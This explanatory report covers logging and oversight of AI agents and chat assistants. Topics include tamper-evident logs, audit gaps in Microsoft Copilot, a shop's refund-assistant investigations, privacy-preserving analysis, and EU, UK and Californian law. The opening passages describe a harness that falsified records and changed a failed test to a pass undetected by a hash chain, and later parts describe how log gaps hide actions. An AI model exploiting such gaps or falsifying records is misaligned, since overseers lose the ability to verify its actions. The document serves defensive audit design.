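In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain makes an agent's record trustworthy. A harness is the program that runs an agent, passes on its tool calls and records what happened. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

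Logs can also be incomplete without sabotage. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, saved records with missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The harness had rejected those calls and recorded neither the calls nor the rejections. Nothing in the records suggested a gap. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

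In one study, comparing two separately kept accounts of each run exposed alterations more reliably than reading one record. When researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. A panel of people flagged 37% and 10%. A separate program kept a second account of each run by recording the harness's traffic with the model and the processes the harness started. On a set of runs for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, comparing the two accounts exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the records contained the full text. A metadata-only log offers fewer details to compare.

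What the second account covers also matters. In a further test, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the record of traffic with the model showed the same false pass. The record of processes showed the real result in all 11 runs where the software test had failed, because it included the test program's own failure signal. For the same reason, the shop needs its payment provider's records, not its model provider's, to show that a customer received her money.

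### The gap in Copilot's audit log

In August 2025, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* revealed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could use a file's contents without the audit log recording the access. Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, had reported the problem to Microsoft in July.

According to Korman, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, first because customers did not need to install anything and then because the flaw was not "critical". It also told him it had no plans to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference a year earlier. After the fix, a test in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*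 (2025) produced a record that listed the files correctly.

Microsoft's first reason makes sense for most flaws in an online service, because the fix protects everyone at once. It works badly for an audit log, because the fix doesn't restore the missing records. A company that investigated a leak that spring might have cleared an employee because the log showed no access to the file. It would need to know that the employee could have opened the file without the log recording it.

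A hash chain would not have revealed the gap, because the existing records were intact. Korman noticed it while testing a product that used the log, when some of the records his actions should have created did not appear.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, used the same method on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four types of administrative action left no record, although Microsoft's documentation said they would. One was turning off an agent's detailed logging, so the log could lack the entry that explained why other data was missing. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. In tests that November, two of the actions again left no record, including turning off detailed logging. Logging of both was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers couldn't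 reproduce the problem. A company should therefore repeat such tests regularly, not only when it sets up the log.

### Finding the missing refunds

The shop can start by having its gateway, the server that receives customers' messages, number each conversation before the rest of the pipeline runs. A jump from 31,406 to 31,408 in the log then shows that a record is missing. If the logging code assigned the numbers instead, an unlogged conversation would never get one and would leave no gap. If the last 200 records of the day disappear, they leave no gap either, so the gateway also has to report its daily total.

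A numbered record for a conversation doesn't show that the log includes every action the assistant took in it. For that, the shop has to compare the log with records that the assistant's code doesn't write:

| Source | What the shop compares | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Conversation numbers and the daily total | Conversations with no record | Unrecorded actions within a recorded conversation |
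| Model provider's bill | Number of model calls | A part of the pipeline that never logs its calls | A few missing calls |
| Payment provider | Request identifier of each refund | Payments with no record, and "paid" records with no payment | Claims that the assistant refused |

The bill is the weakest of these. The shop would have to add the number of model calls to each record, and even then the totals would rarely match exactly, because the code repeats failed calls and the engineers run tests. A separate account for the live assistant would remove the tests from the comparison, but three missing conversations in 50,000 would still be too few to notice.

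The payment provider's list is the most useful. Suppose it has 2,000 refunds for one day and the log has 1,998. Comparing request identifiers gives 1,997 matches and four discrepancies: three payments with no record and one "paid" record with no payment. The totals alone would suggest that only two records were missing.

Two of the unrecorded payments come from a fault in the refund tool. If the payment provider doesn't respond in time, the tool tries again, but the code for the second attempt doesn't write a record. An employee made the third payment by hand, using the assistant's account. The record without a payment belongs to the customer whose refund never arrived. The code wrote "paid" as soon as it sent the instruction, but the provider rejected the payment because her card had expired. A hash chain would not have revealed this error, because the record was false when it was written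 and was not altered afterwards.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an auditor who sees only records the company controls can't confirm that every action an agent took followed policy, however well the company has signed and chained its log. Even if the records contain no violations, they would be the same if the agent had taken one more action, against policy, and the company had left it out. An independent record lets the auditor confirm this only if every relevant action has to pass through the system that writes it. If the assistant could also issue vouchers through another system, the auditor couldn't find those vouchers by matching payments.

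The claim "we log every refund" is easier to disprove than to prove, because a single unlogged refund by the assistant disproves it. But the auditor must be sure that the assistant made the payment, and could mistake the employee's manual payment for one of the assistant's. The shop should give the assistant an account with the payment provider that no person uses.

None of these sources covers refused claims well, so the evidence that the log is complete is weaker for refused claims than for paid ones. The gateway can show that a conversation took place, but a refusal involves no payment, so no outside party can confirm that the assistant refused the claim.

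### Who writes the log and who reads it

Separation of duties means that no one person can both carry out an action and control the record of it. At the shop, the assistant's account should be able to add records but not change or delete them. Engineers who can edit the refund tool should not administer the log, and log administrators should not be able to pay refunds. Turning off logging should require two people and alert someone outside both groups.

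The same principle applies to approvals. Zhao distinguishes between a confirmation recorded by the agent's own interface and a permission issued for a specific action by a separate authorisation system. If the shop hired a reviewer to approve refunds, the authorisation system should fill in the approver's name. Otherwise, a fault in the assistant's code could cause it to record approvals that nobody gave.

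The shop should also record who made each search of the log, when, which account they looked up and why. An employee who looked up his neighbour's refunds would then leave a trace, as long as he couldn't delete it. Schneier and Kelsey go further and give each reader the keys to only certain types of entry. They also expect readers to keep their own logs, which somebody regularly audits. If the shop's staff search the log 20 times a week, a manager can check in a few minutes that each search matches an open complaint.

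Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. The failures that the log records also go unnoticed. An unread log may deter some misconduct and may help an investigator later, but it provides no oversight in the meantime because nobody can intervene. If the shop matched payments every morning, it would find the fault in the refund tool after one day and two unrecorded payments. If it opened the log only when a customer complained, the fault could easily last six months, since customers don't complain about receiving refunds, and leave about 360 payments that the shop could not explain.

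## Investigating a failure without the conversation text

Three complaints reach the shop in one week. A customer says the assistant sent her refund to somebody else. A man says it called him a liar. A woman who writes halting English says it refused her claim for a cracked kettle but paid her sister, who made the same claim in fluent English. The log is complete and nobody has altered it, but it contains no conversation text. The investigating employee has only the log's fields, the payment provider's records and the shop's order database.

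| Complaint | What the records establish | What they suggest | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund sent to the wrong account | The time, the prompt and code versions, the lack of an approver, and whose card received the money | A fault in the code, if other refunds under the same version also went astray | Whether the customer mistyped her order number or the model confused two orders |
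| Insulting reply | He used the assistant at that time, and the output filter passed its replies | A fault in the prompt, if similar complaints began with a new version | What the assistant wrote |
| Worse treatment of customers who write poor English | The assistant refused her claim and paid her sister's | Very little, because no field records how anyone writes | Whether her English made any difference |

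The misdirected refund is the easiest to investigate. The refund tool pays only the card used for the order, so the assistant must have named another customer's order. The employee can't find out why, but the shop can still fix the fault. The tool already checks that the order exists and that the amount isn't too high, and it should also check that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation.

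The insult is harder to investigate because the log records "passed" both for a polite reply and for an insult that the filter missed. The shop can apologise, but it doesn't know whether it needs to change anything.

The outcomes of the sisters' claims are weak evidence by themselves, because the model can decide the same claim differently on different days. The log holds the outcomes of thousands of other claims, but the employee can't sort them by how well the customers wrote.

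### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic faced a larger version of this problem in August and September 2025, when three faults in the systems that run its models made Claude's answers worse. Unlike the shop, it had users' conversations, but as Anthropic explained that September, its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can read them, especially if the user hasn't sent them in as feedback. The engineers therefore couldn't examine the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

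The misrouting began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made this much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

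Metadata could have exposed this fault. If each record had included the request's context length and the server pool that answered it, an engineer could have used one query to count the short requests sent to long-context servers. Reading conversations would probably have been slower, because the text of a misrouted answer doesn't show which server produced it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it logged both fields.

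The corrupted text began on 25 August, after Anthropic misconfigured some servers. A few people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Ordinary metadata would not have revealed this, since a reply with one stray Thai word has a normal length and finish reason. A program could have compared the scripts of the question and the answer as the answer went out and stored a label such as "unexpected script", which nobody could compute later without the text. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

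The remaining fault affected how a model picks each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Anthropic's code used a fast approximate method to find the most likely candidates, but a bug in the compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most likely one. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic could have repeated a sample of these choices with the exact method and logged only whether the two methods agreed, but someone would first have had to suspect the approximate method. Anthropic confirmed the bug in one model, Claude Haiku 3.5. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but removed the faulty code there as a precaution.

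Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic says its privacy controls were one obstacle to the investigation, but it gives more weight to its reliance on noisy evaluations.

One of its remedies was to run evaluations continuously on the live systems. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, it would have taken about 370 test requests to have a 95% chance of including a misrouted one, and at 16%, it would have taken 18. Each test would have had to start a new conversation, because follow-up messages stayed on the same server. Someone would also have had to notice that one answer in 370 was slightly worse, so logging the server pool would have been much simpler.

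### Ways to recover the evidence

The least intrusive way for the shop to get the missing text is to ask the customer for it. A "report this reply" button could send staff the conversation on her screen if she chose to press it. Anthropic says specific examples from users helped it isolate its three faults. The man who complained of the insult might instead send a screenshot, which he could have faked. If the shop had stored a keyed hash of every reply, it could check his text, provided he supplied it exactly. The loss of privacy is small, though a conversation may mention other people who never agreed to share it. Like other complaints, these reports cover only what customers notice and dislike.

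The shop could also keep every conversation for 30 days and then delete it. The man complained within a week, so staff could still read what the assistant wrote to him. But the shop would hold 1.5 million conversations at any time, and a thief could take them all.

Encryption can limit who reads those conversations. Under break-glass access, staff normally can't read content, and any exception needs approval and leaves a record. The shop could encrypt each conversation with a different key and keep the keys in a separate system. The investigator would enter the complaint number and her reason, a colleague from another team would approve the request, and the system would unlock that one conversation for a day.

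Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes similar rules for stored text from business users of its strongest models. By default, no employee can read this text. A small group of approved reviewers may read it in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. They can't suppress or change the record of their access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

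Break-glass access protects customers only while exceptions are rare. If the shop's approver gets 40 requests a day, he may start to grant them as automatically as Claude Code's users approved commands. Break-glass access also works better for investigating single complaints than for finding patterns. Staff would have to open thousands of conversations to find out whether the assistant treats people worse if they write poor English.

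The shop could use a derived label to answer that question without anyone reading the text, but it would have to start computing the label before the complaint arrived. Suppose 10% of claimants write poor English, and the assistant refuses 30% of their claims and 20% of everyone else's. The labelling program recognises 80% of the people who write poor English and wrongly labels 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 claimants, it labels 125, of whom only 80 write poor English. The refusal rate is then about 26% for the labelled group and 20% for the rest, so the measured gap is about six percentage points when the actual gap is ten. As with the "medical" label, the shop could limit the loss of privacy by keeping only weekly totals without account identifiers.

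Replay on synthetic inputs exposes no customer's words. The shop restores the prompt, code and model versions recorded in the log and sends the assistant invented messages. An employee could write 200 valid claims, each in both fluent and halting English with the same facts. If the assistant paid 180 of the fluent versions and 150 of the halting ones, the merits of the claims couldn't explain the difference. This would be better evidence than real conversations, in which people who write poor English may also leave out facts or claim for different things. But its value depends on how closely the employee's invented English resembles what customers write.

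Replay is much less useful for investigating the insult. If the assistant insulted one customer in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing an insult. Seeing one would show only that the assistant can insult people, not that it insulted this man. Replay also becomes impossible once the supplier withdraws the model.

### Clio and Anthropic Insights

Grouped summaries let staff learn about many conversations without reading any. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. It works in four steps:

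1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted. Ordinary code adds simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
2. A program converts the answers to one question into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and groups the close ones.
3. A model writes a title and a short description for each group.
4. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse.

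Anthropic built in four privacy measures. It tells the model to leave out private details when it summarises a conversation, and again when it describes a group of conversations. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private. In a check on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final groups.

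Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the shop could process a day's conversations for about $25.

The 94% applies only to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the company's original tests did not cover questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. A model required to name a fault in every conversation will find one, and it may label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Even for topics, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common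 something is. The shop could get useful leads by asking such a system whether the assistant had been rude, but it would have to calibrate the answers against people's judgment before relying on the percentages.

Clio is good at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. It grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on one topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but Anthropic investigated, found that the accounts were working together and removed the accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single rare case, so it would not help with the insult or the misdirected refund. It might help with the complaint about poor English if the shop counted refusals by how customers wrote.

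The privacy protection isn't absolute. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz recovered medical histories from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic gave researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from summaries it planned to publish, and they could not. But Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit assumed too weak an attacker.

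A system of this kind also needs the conversation text when it runs. The shop could run one every night and delete the day's conversations in the morning, but it could not analyse them again later to answer a new question.

### What zero retention covers

The company that hosts the model also receives everything customers write. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, it does not keep prompts or responses after answering, but these agreements have exceptions.

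By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. Even then, some features store content to work, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse for staff to review. It can also end zero retention on particular models for a particular customer, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read content that OpenAI's classifiers flag. OpenAI also reserves the right to keep a customer's content in encrypted form, which no person reviews unless the law requires it.

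Anthropic has gone further with its strongest models, and since June 2026 has kept their prompts and responses for 30 days, even for customers that had zero retention. Those customers can still have zero retention on other models. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Many businesses declined to use the first of these models, Claude Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, also declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, because that would have exposed its private questions.

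Both companies have since built systems that scan for misuse while the customer controls the stored text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the suspected activity. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the text in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. Its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses.

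Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers temporary zero retention for their "internal business applications". A refund assistant that talks to the public probably doesn't qualify.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's software may have access to text that its staff cannot see, because the software has to decrypt the text to scan it. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

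The shop can't rely on these systems to investigate its complaints, because they look for cyberattacks, stolen credentials and similar threats, not rude replies. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record and that zero retention moves the work of investigation to the customer. If the shop has a zero-retention agreement and its own log holds only metadata, there may be no copy of the conversation text.

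### Should anyone keep the conversations?

Some people think that oversight without the conversation text is too weak for systems that make consequential decisions. If the assistant wrongly refuses a claim, the customer can't easily contest the decision when nobody can see what she told it. The company may also benefit from deleting the text, because doing so removes evidence of its mistakes.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes a related argument about misuse. The company says that effective detection requires keeping data long enough to compare activity across time and accounts, and that a person who reads a flagged case can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular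 and a real risk to its business. Anthropic evidently took the argument seriously, although it announced the softer arrangement within weeks.

Others hold that storing conversations does more harm than the failures it helps to explain. If ten complaints a day required the text, the shop would be storing 50,000 people's conversations for the sake of ten. Thieves can steal stored conversations, and a court can demand them. OpenAI adds that letting the provider keep conversations conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. Deleting conversations prevents anyone from leaking them later, whereas access rules reduce these risks only if staff follow them and the software works.

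Gogia thinks the two AI companies disagree mainly about who should hold the evidence, because no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some data. They have moved closer on this, since both now let business customers hold the text. This may satisfy a bank that doesn't want its AI supplier to read its files, but it doesn't help the bank's own clients, whose conversations the bank now has to store.

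The case for keeping text is strongest where the assistant makes a decision that someone may need to challenge, and the shop can treat those conversations differently from the rest. Suppose the assistant pays 2,000 claims a day and refuses 500. The shop could keep those 2,500 conversations for 30 days under break-glass access and delete questions about deliveries immediately. It would then hold 75,000 conversations instead of 1.5 million. If the man was insulted while asking about a late parcel, he would have to use the report button.

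This compromise works less well for a medical assistant, because the conversations where its advice matters most are also the most sensitive. The assistant's operator has more reason to keep them than the shop does, and would need much stricter rules about who may read them.

### How much the log can reconstruct

The shop's third premise is that logs let people reconstruct what happened. Suppose eight of the day's 20 wrong refunds were for late claims or for incorrect amounts. An employee can find all eight by comparing the payments with the order database. The other 12 went to customers who described damage that the policy doesn't cover, such as one who admitted dropping her kettle. In the log, those refunds look the same as valid ones.

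Investigators can therefore use a metadata-only log to establish what the assistant did, including what it paid, when, to whom and under which version, as long as the shop has checked that the log is complete. They can use it to trace technical faults like Anthropic's misrouting only if engineers chose to log the right fields beforehand. They cannot investigate what the assistant said unless a program labelled the reply at the time or somebody kept the text.

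The reasons for a decision are harder still to recover. A full transcript would show that the customer admitted dropping the kettle and that the assistant paid her anyway, but it might not show why. The assistant may have overlooked the admission or misread the policy, and any explanation it gave her might not be the real reason. The shop could learn more by replaying the conversation several times, changing one detail each time, but it would need the original text.

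## What the law requires of oversight and logs

The law partly determines how long the shop keeps its customers' conversations and whether a person has to check the assistant's refusals. The shop charges in pounds, so UK law applies first. If it also serves customers in the EU, it has to comply with the EU's AI Act and its data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act has more detailed rules on logs and oversight, but they cover only systems it classifies as high-risk. Data-protection law already applies to the refund assistant.

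### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

Under the Act, the provider develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it. The shop is both, because its engineers built the assistant around another company's model.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can override both periods. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so if the assistant were high-risk, the shop's plan to keep refund records for 180 days would be slightly too short.

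Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, since experiments have found that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. A reviewer who knew about the bias and still missed most wrong refunds would satisfy that clause, but probably not the broader requirement that oversight be effective.

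Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how to do the job. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, offers a practical answer in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A company should be able to name the reviewer and show what she may decide, what prompts her to intervene, where she escalates a problem and what happened when the system went wrong, so an organisational chart is not enough.

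None of these articles generally requires a human in the loop for high-risk systems, so a company could comply fully with Article 14 without anyone approving individual outputs. A person on the loop may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

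### Dates, standards and guidance

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and establishing national authorities.

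Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption is hard to apply to an assistant whose engineers change it five times a week. Rewording a greeting is presumably not a significant change, but switching to a new model might be. A company relying on the exemption will need a good record of its changes, which code review can help provide.

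A company that follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards recognised by the EU, is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they had by then published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing those for logging and human oversight.

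Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, covers only which systems are high-risk. The Commission still has to produce guidance on how to meet the logging and oversight requirements. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt a final version of the draft by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

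### Why the refund assistant falls outside, and what would bring it in

Annex III's exhaustive list of high-risk uses does not include deciding refunds on kettles. The shop must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Most of the Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes.

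Classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. If the shop let the assistant decide which customers may pay for a coffee machine in instalments, the assistant would be evaluating creditworthiness, which is on the Annex III list. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the draft guidelines define this as assessing a person's ability and willingness to pay. The law firm William Fry adds that such a system is high-risk whatever else it does, but one used only for pricing is not. Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so looking for false refund claims would not by itself make the assistant high-risk.

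Other changes could have the same effect, such as using the assistant to rank job applicants or evaluate the shop's customer-service staff, or adding a telephone version that infers callers' anger from their voices. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses of biometrics. The Act's definition covers emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes a voice but not the wording of a typed complaint.

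The shop couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by having an employee approve each credit decision, because the European Commission states that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. Splitting the decision among several agents wouldn't help either, because the draft guidelines treat linked components that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system. A disclaimer wouldn't help if the company's own examples or advertising promoted the high-risk use. The Commission also warns that a shop that had bought its assistant from a supplier could take on the provider's duties by putting it to this new use.

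### Whether a metadata-only log can satisfy Article 12

Suppose the assistant now decides on instalments, and its log still holds only metadata. Article 12 requires logging that can record the events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- facilitating the provider's monitoring of the system after release;
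- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

The article's wording is a good argument that metadata can be enough. It refers to "events" and never mentions conversations. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, and these include the input data that led to a match. The legislators evidently knew how to require content but did so for just that one kind of system. They also left the GDPR's limits on personal data in place. Version numbers, outcomes and error types would show many technical faults and changes. Logs only have to "facilitate" monitoring after release, so the provider can fill gaps with complaints, tests and sampled conversations.

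The argument against metadata-only logs is that they can miss risks the law intends logs to identify. If the assistant refuses credit more often to people who write poor English, that is a risk to fundamental rights, and a log without text or a suitable label would not show it. *Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, interprets the purpose of identifying risks as including the identification of inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, and an engineer can't identify a misleading sentence from its token count.

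In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot wrongly telling a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Metadata alone would have shown that he used the chatbot, but not that it misled him.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* discusses this case and argues that even logs with inputs and outputs are insufficient when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording who had authority at each stage, when oversight took place and who was responsible for the final decision. In a post on a Commission discussion forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri (2026) similarly observes that a recorded override doesn't show what the reviewer saw or whether she could still intervene. The shop could record some of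 this without storing any conversation, by logging which version of the screen the clerk used, how long she had it open and whether the decision was still reversible.

No court has decided whether a metadata-only log satisfies the duty, which does not yet apply. The wording probably allows one for a system whose serious risks show up in its metadata, but such a log is poorly suited to a lending assistant that reaches decisions through conversation. It would be safer for that log to record the facts the assistant relied on, such as income and existing debts, and to include a reference to the conversation, which is kept in a separate, encrypted store. A provider that still chooses metadata alone should write down each risk it has identified and the field that would reveal it. Any risk that no field would reveal needs another form of monitoring.

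### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

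Under guidance that EU data-protection regulators finalised in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by adding an employee to the process. The oversight must be meaningful, and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that employees had made its decisions to deactivate drivers suspected of fraud, finding their involvement hardly more than symbolic.

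The Court of Justice went further that December in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had little protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, so the judgment leaves open how often a lender must depart from the score before the decision counts as the lender's own.

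The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies may make most significant decisions this way if they inform people and offer them human intervention and a way to contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as a customer's mention of her burned hand, are still subject to stricter limits.

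California's privacy agency has the most specific test, in regulations that companies already using such technology must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a company uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must satisfy all three parts of the test in the last row:

| | Decisions covered | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
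| EU | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Exercise real influence, with authority and competence to change the result |
| UK | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Be meaningfully involved in taking the decision |
| California | Finance and lending, housing, education, employment and health care | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |

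Suppose the assistant recommends 500 refusals a day, and a clerk accepts them all in an hour, spending about seven seconds on each. If she sees only the recommendation, she fails the Californian test, because she analyses nothing else. She would very probably fail the EU and UK tests too, even if her job description gives her full authority.

As at the refund desk, a record of accepting every decision isn't conclusive unless someone knows how many of the decisions were wrong. If 1% were wrong, the clerk would accept about 150 wrong refusals in a month. A regulator would also want to know whether she opened the orders, how long she took and whether her manager had ever let her overturn a refusal.

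The clerk may make no legal difference when the shop refuses a refund on a £30 kettle. Refused refunds are not on California's list, and they probably affect most customers too little for the EU and UK rules to apply, though a large refund owed to someone with little money would be harder to dismiss. If the same clerk accepts every refusal of credit, each of the three sets of rules is likely to apply to customers in its territory. The shop would do better to admit that the decisions are automated, where the law allows this, and have her handle appeals instead. If 20 customers a day appealed, she could spend ten minutes on each and finish in three hours and 20 minutes.

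The EU rules may change. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case.

### Pressure to delete and pressure to keep

Data minimisation, a principle of both the GDPR and UK law, limits personal data to what a company needs for its purpose. A related principle limits how long the company may keep it. Storing every conversation forever because one might be useful would breach both. Keeping the conversations behind refund decisions for 30 days is much easier to justify, because customers may dispute them. The same principles apply to the metadata log, even with random account identifiers, because the shop can match them to customers.

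Customers can also ask for a copy of their personal data, which the shop normally has to provide within a month. The copy has to include any conversation the shop still holds and the log entries linked to the customer's account. The shop does not have to recreate text it deleted on schedule before the request, but in the UK it is a criminal offence to delete text after a request in order to avoid disclosing it.

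People subject to a solely automated decision can also ask for an explanation. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the system had used and how, in terms she could understand. A company would struggle to provide that explanation if it had kept only the time, the model version and the word "refused".

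Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the publishers wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero-retention agreements.

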